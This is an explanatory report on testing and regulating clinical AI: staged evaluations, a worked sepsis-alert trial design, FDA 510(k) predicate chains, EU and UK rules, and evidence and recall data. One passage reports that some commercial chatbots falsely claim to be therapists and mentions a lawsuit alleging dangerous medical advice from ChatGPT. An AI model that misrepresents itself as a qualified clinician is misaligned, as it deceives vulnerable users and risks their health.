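The framework by You and colleagues also covers tools that may not count as medical devices. Anbil and Khot give examples for each phase. In phase 1, a team used a large language model to search old patient notes for people who might qualify for a clinical trial, which put no patient at risk. The phase 2 examples include software that predicted which emergency patients would need a hospital bed. Its developers hid the predictions from staff while they refined its accuracy. In phase 3, Stanford and Mass General Brigham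 piloted software that drafts clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. Researchers compared the drafts with notes written by clinicians, and measured burnout. The phase 4 example is Clickbusters, a Vanderbilt programme that repeatedly reviews computerised alerts to make them more useful.

The two schemes differ on when clinicians should first use the software. Park and colleagues want users involved from the start, in simulations and small pilots. In the scheme by You and colleagues, the output stays hidden from most staff through phase 2, so a hospital could reach broad deployment knowing a lot about the software's accuracy but little about how people respond to it. That scheme's phase 3 is also easier to pass, since the note-writing pilot measured the quality of notes and the well-being of doctors. That is a reasonable test for a product marketed only as saving doctors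 time, but not for a sepsis alert, whose purpose is to keep patients alive.

### Running the software in the dark

Both schemes can accommodate shadow deployment, which some researchers call silent mode. A hospital runs the system on live patient data but hides its output from the people giving care. *Artificial Intelligence in Adult Cardiovascular Medicine and Surgery* ranks such studies between studies on historical data and studies of systems that clinicians use.

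Shadow deployment reveals faults that tests on stored records miss. A stored record may list a blood test result under the time a nurse drew the sample, even though the result reached the computer two hours later. Software tested on that record gets the result two hours earlier than it would in real life. The software may also have learned that patients whose doctors order certain tests often have sepsis. It will then score well on old records just by repeating what the doctor already suspected. On live data, researchers can check how many of its alarms come before treatment starts.

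The method is ethically difficult because researchers who watch the hidden output as it arrives may see an alarm for a patient nobody is treating. They have to decide in the study plan whether to tell the ward. Telling the ward spoils part of the comparison, but staying silent may withhold a correct warning. Looking at the output only after patients have gone home avoids some of this difficulty, but then the output cannot help anyone in the meantime.

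Surgical software could do harm faster than a ward alert. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* covers systems that identify structures during gallbladder operations, where cutting the wrong duct causes lasting injury. It recommends stronger evidence the closer the output comes to an irreversible action. Developers would first test a fixed version on data from other hospitals and later dates, then run it silently, then try it in small live studies, and only then compare it with ordinary surgery. Because major bile duct injuries are rare, the comparison would probably need many hospitals and long follow-up.

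### What researchers should report

Test results are of little use to others if the published account leaves out how the software was used, so experts have written reporting checklists for each stage. In *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) introduced DECIDE-AI, which 151 experts from 18 countries helped to develop. It covers small live studies, in which the software influences the care of actual patients for the first time. Vasey and colleagues liken these to phases 1 and 2 for drugs. The 27 items focus on the system's usefulness at small scale, its safety, how people interact with it, and what a larger trial would need.

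SPIRIT-AI covers trial plans, and CONSORT-AI covers reports of trial results. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) added 14 AI items to the CONSORT checklist for randomised trials. Authors should state which version of the algorithm they used, how its output affected decisions, and what they did with poor or missing data. They should also give separate entry criteria for patients and for the data. The data criteria matter because an image reader that rejects blurred scans may do well in a trial that excludes them but badly in a clinic where a fifth of scans are blurred.

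When Liu and colleagues searched the American trial registry in May 2019, they found 316 trials involving AI, of which 62 were complete and seven had published results. The checklists make such results easier to judge, but they don't require anyone to run a trial, and a report can follow them fully and still describe a weak trial.

### A sepsis alert, stage by stage

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. A hospital might want software that reads patients' records and warns staff when sepsis is developing. In this example, the hospital has decided that the alert must catch at least 80% of cases. The limits in the table are illustrations, and a real hospital would set its own before seeing any results.

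| Stage | Question | Design | Stop or go back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored records | Does the alert recognise sepsis in this hospital's patients? | Run a fixed version on last year's records, while specialists who cannot see its output decide who had sepsis | It catches fewer than 167 of 196 patients with sepsis |
| Simulation | Do staff understand the alert, and question it when it is wrong? | Nurses and doctors work through invented cases, some with false alarms | More than one in ten act on a plainly wrong alarm |
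| Shadow deployment | Does it work on live data, early enough to matter? | Run it out of sight on all wards for three months | Sensitivity is below 80%, or half the correct alarms come after treatment has begun |
| Small live study | Do staff act on it without causing harm? | Show the alarms on two wards for three months | Staff ignore most correct alarms, or many more uninfected patients get antibiotics |
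| Randomised trial | Do fewer patients die? | Assign wards by chance to visible or hidden alarms | An independent committee finds clear harm, or no realistic chance of benefit, at a planned check |
| Monitoring | Does it still work here? | Review alarms and missed cases at regular intervals | Sensitivity drops below 80%, in which case the hospital switches it off until someone finds out why |

Before any of this, the hospital has to decide what counts as sepsis. In 2016, new international guidelines replaced a definition based on signs of inflammation with one based on organ damage. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) report in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* that models trained on the old definition performed erratically against the new one. An alert can therefore fail the first stage because its developers and the hospital define sepsis differently.

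The hospital also has to choose the risk score that triggers an alarm. Suppose 100 of 2,000 patients have sepsis. At a low threshold, the alert might have a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%, giving 85 correct alarms and 190 false ones. At a higher threshold, the figures might be 70% and 97%, giving 70 correct alarms and 57 false ones. The higher threshold produces 133 fewer false alarms but misses 15 more patients with sepsis. Which is better depends on how much harm a missed case does and how many false alarms nurses will tolerate before they start ignoring every alarm. With a sensitivity floor of 80%, this hospital has to accept the lower threshold.

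### How many patients each stage needs

For the first stage, the hospital wants to estimate sensitivity with reasonable precision. If *p* is the expected sensitivity and *d* the margin of error, then at 95% confidence:

patients with sepsis needed = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

With an expected sensitivity of 85% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives 1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 0.05², or about 196 patients with sepsis. If 5% of patients have sepsis, the hospital needs the records of about 3,920 patients.

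If the alert catches 167 of the 196, its measured sensitivity is about 85%, with a margin of error from 80% to 90%, so the result just meets the hospital's minimum. However, an alert whose true sensitivity is exactly 85% would catch fewer than 167 about half the time by chance. A hospital that expects only 85% should therefore use more records or set a lower minimum.

The randomised trial asks whether fewer patients die, which takes far more people. Suppose that 15% of the patients for whom the software raises an alarm currently die, and the hospital hopes that visible alarms will reduce this to 13%. Trials conventionally accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none, and aim for an 80% chance, called power, of detecting a real one. These choices supply the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula, where *p₁* and *p₂* are the two death rates:

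patients per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

To detect a fall in mortality from 15% to 13%, the trial would need about 4,700 patients in each arm, or 9,400 in all. This is more than in most phase 3 drug trials because a fall of two percentage points is a small effect, though it would save 20 lives in every 1,000 such patients. Detecting a fall of one point, from 15% to 14%, would take about 19,400 patients per arm. Researchers could use fewer patients if they instead measured how quickly patients received antibiotics, but they would again be relying on a surrogate outcome.

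The result also depends on which patients researchers count. If they compared deaths among everyone diagnosed with sepsis, the alert could look effective without saving anybody. Doctors who receive alarms will look harder for sepsis and diagnose milder cases in patients who would have survived anyway, so the death rate among diagnosed patients will fall. Researchers can avoid this problem by running the software on the comparison wards with its output hidden, then comparing deaths among all patients who set off an alarm, whether or not anybody saw it.

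### Randomising wards instead of patients

The calculation so far assumes that patients are randomised individually. This is a problem for an alert, because a nurse who has seen alarms for some patients may watch the others more closely, which also benefits the comparison group. Park and colleagues suggest that it may be better to randomise whole groups of users or facilities, which is called a cluster trial.

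Patients on the same ward share staff, routines and infections, so their outcomes resemble each other, and each extra patient adds less information than a stranger would. The intracluster correlation measures the resemblance, as the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clusters and not within them. For clusters of *m* patients with an intracluster correlation of *ρ*, the sample must grow by this factor:

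design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 200 patients per ward and a correlation of only 0.01, the factor is 1 + 199 × 0.01, or 2.99. The trial then needs about 14,100 patients per arm, on 71 wards. Across both arms, that is 142 wards and more than 28,000 patients.

Keeping the same wards in the trial for longer adds less and less information. At this correlation, 200 patients from one ward provide as much information as about 67 independent patients, 1,000 provide as much as about 91, and no number provides more than 100 would. The trial needs more wards, which usually means more hospitals. Even a very large hospital is unlikely to establish on its own whether its sepsis alert saves lives.

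In a stepped-wedge trial, every site starts without the software, and groups of sites switch it on at set dates in a random order. Hospitals find this easier to agree to because they all get the software eventually. But more sites use the software in later months, so researchers must separate its effect from other changes over the same period, such as a new antibiotic policy or a bad winter for flu. Park and colleagues consider the design desirable when people expect the software to help. However, the trial is supposed to check that expectation. Every site has exposed its patients to the software by the time the result comes in, so the design gives up some of the protection that testing in stages was meant to provide.

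A simple before-and-after comparison is even cheaper, but in the later period it has no group without the software. If deaths from sepsis were already falling, the alert will appear to have caused the decline.

Whatever the design, researchers cannot hide the alarms from the staff who are supposed to respond to them, and knowing about the trial may make them more careful. Researchers usually address this in part by choosing an outcome that leaves little room for opinion, such as death, or by having the outcome judged by people who don't know which ward the patient was on.

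### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Software has no dose in the way a drug does. Phase 1 drug trials start with a low dose because toxicity generally grows with the amount of drug in the body, so researchers can learn about the risks of a larger dose from volunteers on a smaller one. Park and colleagues treat the choice of alarm threshold as the counterpart, and like a dose, it involves a compromise between benefit and harm. But no threshold is reliably low-risk, because raising it reduces false alarms but causes more patients to be missed.

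Early testing also puts patients at less risk with AI than with drugs. Learning how a new drug behaves in people requires giving it to someone, whereas a team can run an alert on 100,000 stored records before it affects a single patient. That makes early testing of AI quick and cheap, and leaves little excuse for skipping it. The number of records can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. A study of 100,000 records is far larger than any phase 3 trial mentioned here, but it answers a phase 0 question, because no clinician has responded to the software and no patient's treatment has changed. Once clinicians can see the alarms, there is a fairly strong case for limiting exposure, because a hospital group can switch on an alert at every site on the same day, while a drug reaches patients one prescription at a time.

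A drug acts directly on the body once a patient takes it, but an alert helps only if the people who read it respond. Fosset and colleagues point out that a model can remain as accurate as ever but stop helping patients because staff have changed how they work and no longer act on it. A successful alarm can also be recorded as a false one, because early treatment may prevent the sepsis it predicted. Software retrained on such records may then learn to classify similar patients as not at risk.

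Fosset and colleagues conclude that conventional randomised trials are poorly suited to clinical AI, partly because developers may have replaced the software by the time the results appear. This is a good argument against slow, rigid trials, but a weaker one against randomisation. In their own scheme, hospitals monitor both the software's performance and patients' outcomes. Fosset and colleagues accept that neither kind of monitoring can establish whether the software caused an improvement, so they still rely on more flexible forms of trial for that.

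Their point about location is harder to answer. They cite models for predicting how patients with schizophrenia will respond to antipsychotic drugs, which did well in the setting where they were trained but little better than chance elsewhere. Drug results vary between places too, which is why the FDA likes a pivotal trial to have several sites, but a sepsis alert's inputs, unlike a tablet's chemistry, also depend on how a hospital records blood pressure. Even after a successful trial at 142 wards, a hospital that did not take part has reason to repeat the cheap stages, especially shadow deployment, on its own patients.

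That is harder for small hospitals. A hospital with 50 sepsis cases a year would need about four years to collect the 196 that the first formula requires. After one year, it could estimate the alert's sensitivity only to within about 10 percentage points, so an alert that seemed to catch 85% of cases might be catching 75%.

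## How does clinical AI reach patients now?

A small hospital that cannot spend four years testing an alert has to rely largely on the evidence the alert's maker gave a regulator. In the United States, that evidence usually comes from a 510(k) submission, in which the maker argues that its product is equivalent to one already on sale.

The FDA publishes a list of the AI devices it has authorised. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) analysed the version last updated on 4 September 2026, which had 1,614 entries with decisions dated up to the end of June. Annual authorisations rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025.

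| Specialty panel leading the review | 510(k) | De Novo | PMA | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 1,212 | 9 | 9 | 1,230 |
| Cardiovascular | 144 | 6 | 4 | 154 |
| Neurology | 69 | 4 | 0 | 73 |
| All others | 128 | 21 | 8 | 157 |
| All entries | 1,553 (96.2%) | 40 (2.5%) | 21 (1.3%) | 1,614 |

Each entry on the FDA's list is an authorisation, and a substantially changed version of a product usually needs its own, unless the maker has an authorised change control plan. Alshahrani estimates that the list contains about 1,195 different products. The list also omits some devices. According to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, staff find devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in published summaries, and they add some late. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug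 Administration*, counted 168 devices authorised in 2024 when they consulted the list in May 2025. Alshahrani's later copy has 235 for that year.

In about a quarter of the entries, the AI is built into a scanner or another imaging machine, where it typically reduces image noise or helps position the patient. Radiologists may be less aware of this AI than of a separate program that marks tumours.

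Radiology accounts for 76% of the list. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, note that hospitals adopted a common digital format for scans decades before other specialties had anything similar, which gave developers plenty of scans for training software. Radiology also had predicates early, starting with a mammography tool in 1998. Only 1.5% of radiology entries used De Novo or PMA, compared with 11.2% of the rest.

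Radiology's share of FDA AI device approvals has fallen from a peak of 86% in 2020–22 to 77% since 2023, as makers brought out more sleep apnoea tests, surgical navigation systems and software that detects polyps during a colonoscopy. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* notes that no device had come through a psychiatry panel by the end of 2025. This is partly because the FDA lists aids to diagnosing autism under neurology.

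### How one device leads to another

In 2018, the FDA granted a De Novo request for software that looks for a blocked large artery on a brain scan and notifies the stroke team. The decision created a new category of device with its own special controls. Makers have since obtained 85 more clearances in that category, which Alshahrani traces to 27 company groups. Of the 40 De Novo grants on the whole list, 22 have led to a total of 181 later clearances.

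Review is much faster for a device that follows an existing one than for a device that starts a new category. Almarie and colleagues found that the devices authorised in 2024 had a median review time of 151 days for a 510(k) and 372 days for a De Novo request.

The predicate does not have to use AI. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) found that more than a third of the products cleared between 2019 and 2021 originated from devices without AI. Of the 141 predicates that makers cited in 2024, 50 were not on the FDA's AI list. A predicate without AI can be reasonable, for example when a program measures a heart chamber that technicians used to measure by hand with older software, because its results can be compared with theirs.

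Comparisons between devices with different medical uses are harder to defend. Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Black Box*, traced the predicates of 98 radiology tools that detect, diagnose or prioritise findings on scans. All 25 tools that help with diagnosis traced back to two De Novo devices, QuantX for breast lesions and OsteoDetect for broken bones.

| Original device | Later device in the chain | Device further down |
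|---|---|---|
| OsteoDetect: broken bones | Transpara: breast cancer on mammograms | A tool for prostate cancer |
| OsteoDetect: broken bones | BoneView: broken bones | Critical Care: collapsed lung |
| QuantX: breast lesions | Koios DS: breast lesions on ultrasound | EchoGo Pro: coronary artery disease on ultrasound |

The law requires a device to have the same intended use as its predicate, but a regulator can describe that use narrowly or broadly. The FDA's category for QuantX, for example, covers any lesion suspicious for cancer on several kinds of scan. Youssef and colleagues conclude that these claims of equivalence may meet the legal definition but are "far from true equivalence in diagnostic function".

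They found no such mismatch among the 67 triage tools, which flag the scans staff should read first. All of these tools descend from the stroke software, but fewer than half analyze brain scans. The tools use findings in similar ways, but that is little evidence that the findings are equally easy to detect.

*Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that each maker's data must support the specific use it claims, so a chain like this does not let a mammogram reader qualify on its performance with broken wrists. But later makers can generally meet the same kind of standard as the first. If the first company measured accuracy on stored scans, later ones can do the same, and a product can be several steps from the original without anyone having checked whether patients did better. According to HealthDay (2026), researchers found evaluations of patient outcomes for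 only three of 1,357 authorised AI devices.

General-purpose products may have even less evidence for specific clinical tasks. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* notes that their makers generally do not submit results for such tasks. A company could therefore obtain clearance for software that makes scans clearer without showing how well radiologists find small liver tumours on the processed images.

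Small losses can also add up over several generations. Suppose each new tool's study is large enough to detect a three-point fall in sensitivity but not a 1.5-point one. Sensitivity could then drop from 90% to 79.5% over seven successive tools, with each appearing as good as the one before. A fixed minimum sensitivity would prevent this, and the FDA can set one in the special controls for a device category.

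### The metal-on-metal hips

Metal-on-metal hip implants, in which a metal ball moves inside a metal cup, show how badly a long chain of 510(k) clearances can turn out. The FDA classed them as high-risk (class III), but they reached the American market without clinical trials. This was legal because the 1976 law let makers of some class III devices keep using the 510(k) route until the FDA called for full PMA applications, which it had not yet done for these implants.

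UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) reports that the rate of repeat surgery for metal-on-metal hip implants was often at least four times the rate for traditional ones. The metal-on-metal implants could be very painful and release chromium into the blood. Rita Redberg, a UCSF cardiologist, warned that some patients would need walkers or wheelchairs after a second, third or fourth operation.

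*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), which Redberg co-wrote, traced the ASR implant to 95 earlier devices. Makers could claim equivalence to parts of older products as well as whole ones, so a company could combine features of several implants into a new one that nobody had tested in patients.

Australia keeps a national register of joint replacements, including repeat operations. According to the article, as quoted by RAPS, an association for people who work in device and drug regulation, the ASR hip's high failure rate was evident in the register after nine months and then worsened. A trial might therefore have exposed the problem before thousands of patients had the implant. The maker, DePuy, recalled the ASR in 2010. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012) records that in May 2011 the FDA ordered makers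 of metal-on-metal hips to study products that surgeons had already implanted.

A company could still use a voluntarily recalled device as a predicate unless the FDA had ordered it off the market or a court had found its labelling false or misleading.

Long predicate chains are common among some other devices. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined 77 meshes cleared between 2013 and 2015. The median mesh had 33 ancestors over about seven generations, and one had 165. Many AI chains are still short, but they could lengthen quickly. The median predicate in Almarie and colleagues' study had been on the market for 2.2 years, and at that pace a chain would reach seven generations in about 15 years.

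Software is easier to withdraw than a hip implant, because a hospital can switch it off without operating on anyone. But the Australian register recorded repeat hip operations, and there is no comparable count of missed diagnoses.

### The Institute of Medicine's verdict

The FDA had already commissioned an outside review in September 2009, asking the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, to judge whether the 510(k) process protected patients and promoted innovation. The Institute's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) concluded that, with some exceptions, the process was not designed to find out whether a device is safe and effective.

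The committee starts with the first predicates, the devices already on sale in 1976. Expert panels sorted those devices into classes by type but did not assess whether each one was safe and effective. A clearance based on such a predicate is reassuring only if someone has since shown that the predicate was safe and effective.

Reviewers can ask for clinical data on new technology, but the committee found that nearly all devices with such technology were still judged equivalent. It advised the FDA to stop investing in the process and gather the information needed to design a replacement, which would cover devices before and after they went on sale. It did not design one itself because it thought the available information was inadequate.

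On the day the report was released, the FDA (2011) pointed out that the recommendations were not binding. Jeffrey Shuren, then head of the agency's device centre, said the process "should not be eliminated" but the agency was open to other proposals. He added that many of the findings matched improvements already under way. California Healthline's *IOM Says FDA Should Overhaul 510(k) Medical Device Approval Process* reports that the device industry's trade group rejected the report. Congress has not replaced the 510(k) process.

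Pilot (2011) defended the 510(k) process in *Stifling Medical Device Innovation*, written for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Pilot argued that increasingly burdensome regulation was already driving research and development to Europe. The Institute of Medicine had looked for evidence and concluded that nobody could tell whether the process helped or hindered innovation.

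Equivalence makes most sense when the new device is a modest revision of the old one. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* covers AI for intensive care, where 24 of 27 American products came through the 510(k) route. They typically differed from their predicates in small ways, such as an improved algorithm, an extra source of data or the exclusion of children. A large trial for every such revision would be expensive and would usually reveal little. But three products had predicates intended for different conditions, parts of the body and types of image, and the argument for relying on equivalence is much weaker for these.

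The Institute of Medicine also saw no public-health crisis from unsafe or ineffective devices, and thought that long use of older devices justified some confidence in them. This gives the FDA's position only limited support, because the same committee found the information collected after sale too poor to be a useful guide to safety. Long use is also little reason for confidence in AI devices, since 60% of the authorisations on the FDA's list date from 2023 or later.

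### An eye test that began with a trial

IDx-DR shows that a maker can test clinical AI on the patients it is meant for before selling it. The software examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye's blood vessels that can blind people with diabetes. Staff at an ordinary clinic take the photographs, and the software decides whether the patient should see an eye specialist, without a doctor having to interpret the images. This was new, so the company used the De Novo route, and the FDA authorised the product in April 2018.

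Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company, led a prospective trial, in which the researchers fixed their plan before enrolling patients. They recruited 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Specialists at a separate reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes, and the researchers compared those grades with the software's answers.

The software achieved 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, above the targets of 85% and 82.5% that the researchers had set beforehand. Of the 819 participants with complete results, 198 had the level of disease the software was supposed to detect. With that many cases, the margin of error on sensitivity ran from about 82% to 91%, so the true figure could be a little below the target.

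The trial tested the whole system the company planned to sell, with clinic staff who were new to retinal photography taking the pictures. A test on stored photographs would not have revealed how often these staff took pictures the software could not read. The trial did not show that the system reduced blindness, which also depends on whether patients keep their specialist appointments and get treatment in time.

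The FDA's special controls for this category require clinical performance data. A later company can name IDx-DR as its predicate, but it still has to show how its own product performs. A chain of equivalence claims can therefore keep a demanding standard if the first device had to meet one.

### What needs no premarket review

Much of the AI that clinicians and patients use does not appear on the FDA's list. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a device. The exclusion applies only if:

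- the software does not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces;
- it works with medical information, such as a patient's record or treatment guidelines;
- it advises health professionals, not patients;
- the professional can independently review the basis for its advice, and so does not have to rely mainly on the software.

Software that reads medical images fails the first condition, but a program that lists the recommended treatments for high blood pressure, with the guideline behind each one, can meet all four. Machine learning makes the last condition hard to meet. A sepsis alert may combine hundreds of values from a patient's record into one score, and a nurse cannot easily check how the software arrived at it.

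In January 2026, the FDA loosened its guidance on clinical software and wellness products. The agency had previously expected excluded software to offer a choice of options. It now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The wellness guidance lets consumer gadgets report more body measurements without review, as long as the maker does not claim to diagnose or treat disease.

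The FDA has not changed its approach to software that still counts as a device, according to Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer interviewed by the trade publication MedTech Dive in September 2026. She describes most medical tools that use generative AI, meaning AI that produces open-ended text, speech or images, as "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". By the time of the interview, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. The agency published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August. Companies have concentrated on products that fall outside the device rules.

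Many of these tools are administrative. Software that turns a doctor-patient conversation into a clinical note generally falls outside premarket review because its stated purpose is paperwork. But it can still cause medical harm. If the draft note leaves out a drug allergy and the doctor does not notice, the next doctor may prescribe that drug.

Clinical AI also reaches patients through wellness features. In 2024, the diabetes company Dexcom added generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors to give users personal recommendations based on their readings. Dexcom said the feature did not need a premarket submission.

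Tools that hospitals build themselves also largely escape FDA review. The duty to file a 510(k) falls on companies that plan to distribute a device commercially. A hospital that writes a sepsis alert for its own wards is not selling it, and in practice hospitals use such tools without submitting them to the agency, so patients depend on the hospital's own checks. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that academic medical centres such as hers examine AI tools closely, but that it remains unclear who should make sure a system keeps working well. Smaller hospitals may lack the staff to examine tools as closely.

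Consumer chatbots are probably the largest regulatory gap, since anyone can ask one a medical question. Regulation depends mainly on the intended use a maker claims, and chatbot makers generally avoid claiming that their products diagnose or treat illness. People use them for medical purposes anyway. Experts at a 2025 FDA advisory meeting heard that nearly a quarter of people who use large language models had used one for mental health, and that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists.

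OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, moving closer to the kind of product the FDA regulates. McCarty (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory divide*, suggests that professional use of the product could bring the company under FDA scrutiny. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging, among other things, that ChatGPT had given dangerous medical advice. A court can award compensation or order changes to a product, but only after people have used it.

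### Europe and Britain

Under Rule 11 of the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in a patient's health or lead to surgery, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Most software that reads medical images falls into one of these classes and therefore needs a certificate from a notified body.

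Companies can still argue that a product doesn't inform a medical decision. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* considers software that flags possible brain bleeds and moves those scans up a radiologist's list. The maker might call it a workflow tool, since it makes no diagnosis and a radiologist eventually reads every scan. But if the software misses a bleed, that patient may wait longer for treatment. Tools like this are sold in Europe as medical devices. American makers of similar software also go through device review, mostly by citing earlier triage tools as predicates.

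Hospitals in the European Union may make medical devices for their own patients without a CE mark, but they must document how they made the device, review experience from using it, and justify why no equivalent product on the market would meet their patients' needs. This gives regulators more to inspect than the American arrangement does, although no notified body examines the software before the hospital uses it.

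The AI Act of 2024 adds a second set of rules. Under the Act, AI is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs a notified body's assessment. Makers of high-risk AI must manage the quality of their training data, keep automatic logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. A single assessment can cover both laws. The Act originally set these duties to start in August 2027 for medical devices.

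The European Commission has since proposed loosening the link between the two laws. In November 2025, it proposed postponing the duties for AI in regulated products until August 2028 at the latest. In December, as part of a wider revision of the device rules, it proposed that the high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to medical devices. The Commission could instead add AI requirements through device law. Supporters want to spare companies overlapping paperwork. The risk is that protections written for AI, such as those on training data, would depend on later Commission decisions.

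Britain still bases its device regulations on the directives that the EU replaced in 2017. These rules let makers place a good deal of software in the lowest class and declare for themselves that it complies. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) plans to tighten the rules, though Shanmugam and colleagues note that it also wants to stay aligned with Europe.

In 2024, the MHRA launched the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies work with the regulator and the health service on products that don't fit well within existing rules. Participants have studied how to detect false statements in AI-generated text and how to monitor software once hospitals are using it. Taking part does not authorise a product for sale, so the programme mainly helps the regulator learn what evidence to ask for.

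The agency set up a National Commission on the regulation of AI in healthcare in September 2025, with recommendations due in 2026. Its chair is Alastair Denniston, an ophthalmologist who helped write the CONSORT-AI checklist. The commission's questions include how regulators, companies, hospitals and clinicians should share responsibility when an AI system harms a patient.

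## What evidence do AI devices have, and how have they fared?

A 510(k) submission does not have to include a study in patients, but a maker can choose to do one. The FDA publishes a summary for most of the devices it authorises. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public documents for all 903 AI devices on the agency's list at the end of August 2024. It found a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%). The documents for 218 (24%) stated that no such study had been done, and those for the other 180 were unclear.

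A "clinical performance study" can be as simple as running the software on old scans. Of the 505 studies, 193 were retrospective, meaning they used data collected earlier, 41 were prospective but not randomised, and 12 were randomised. The documents did not give a design for the remaining 259. Only 145 studies had separate results for men and women, and 117 had results by age group, so a hospital that mostly treats people over 75 usually could not look up how well a product works for them.

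These figures measure what makers and the FDA disclosed. FDA reviewers see the whole submission, and some makers may have done studies that the summary omits. Hospitals, however, have to choose products based largely on what is public.

### Three devices out of 1,357

The most widely quoted figure on this subject comes from Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. They looked for evidence on every AI device authorised up to 5 December 2025. One program searched PubMed, an index of medical papers, for device and company names combined with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". A second collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's summary pages, and the researchers then checked whether those trials had led to publications.

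Thirty-four devices were linked to a registered trial. Twelve had posted results in the registry, and three had a trial whose main outcome mattered directly to patients, such as death, serious illness, hospital readmission or quality of life. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main outcome was accuracy or another surrogate measure. Only nine trials enrolled more than 500 people.

The count of three is almost certainly too low. Windecker and colleagues had found 53 devices with a prospective or randomised study on a shorter list, which suggests that the search for registration numbers missed many studies. The search would also tend to miss a trial that a university began after the FDA's decision, unless the published abstract named the product. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted. The list is also a broad denominator, since it includes software that reduces noise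 in scans, for which few people would expect a trial with deaths as the outcome. But even ten times as many would be only about 2% of the list.

### What counts as a recall

Because there are so few trials, researchers use recalls as a sign of which products go wrong. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) quotes the federal rule, which defines a recall as a company's "removal or correction" of a product that the FDA considers to be in violation of the law. Companies start nearly all recalls themselves. For software, the correction may be an update or a warning to users, so hospitals can keep using a recalled product.

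Windecker and colleagues found that makers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices (4.8%), half of them within 1.2 years of authorisation. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found that 60 (6.3%) had been recalled at least once. The 60 devices had 182 recall events, though a single fault that affects five products counts as five events. Of the 182, 79 (43%) happened within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general. These early recalls suggest that many of the faults were present when the FDA cleared the devices.

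Chen and colleagues compared the causes of 162 AI device recalls with those of about 43,000 other 510(k) recalls. Software design accounted for 42% of the AI recalls and 7% of the others. In another 23% of the AI recalls, the company was still investigating the cause. The reported causes come mainly from the companies' own analyses.

A trial would miss many software faults. Suppose a program attaches a result to the wrong patient once in every 10,000 uses. A trial of 900 people, the size of the one for the IDx-DR eye test, would have about a 9% chance of including a case. Engineers are more likely to find such a fault by feeding the program awkward inputs. But when Lee and colleagues sorted 182 recall events by what went wrong, they classed 109 as diagnostic or measurement errors. A study in patients could have caught some of these, particularly if the device was often wrong.

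### Does thin evidence lead to recalls?

Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, re-examined the 903 devices and found a similar pattern. Makers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. The pattern looks different when the studies are split by design using Windecker and colleagues' published counts, so it may not mean that better testing prevents recalls.

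| Clinical study in the FDA's public documents | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised | 12 | 1 (8.3%) |
| Prospective, not randomised | 41 | 3 (7.3%) |
| Retrospective | 193 | 1 (0.5%) |
| Design not stated | 259 | 8 (3.1%) |
| No study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Unclear whether there was a study | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

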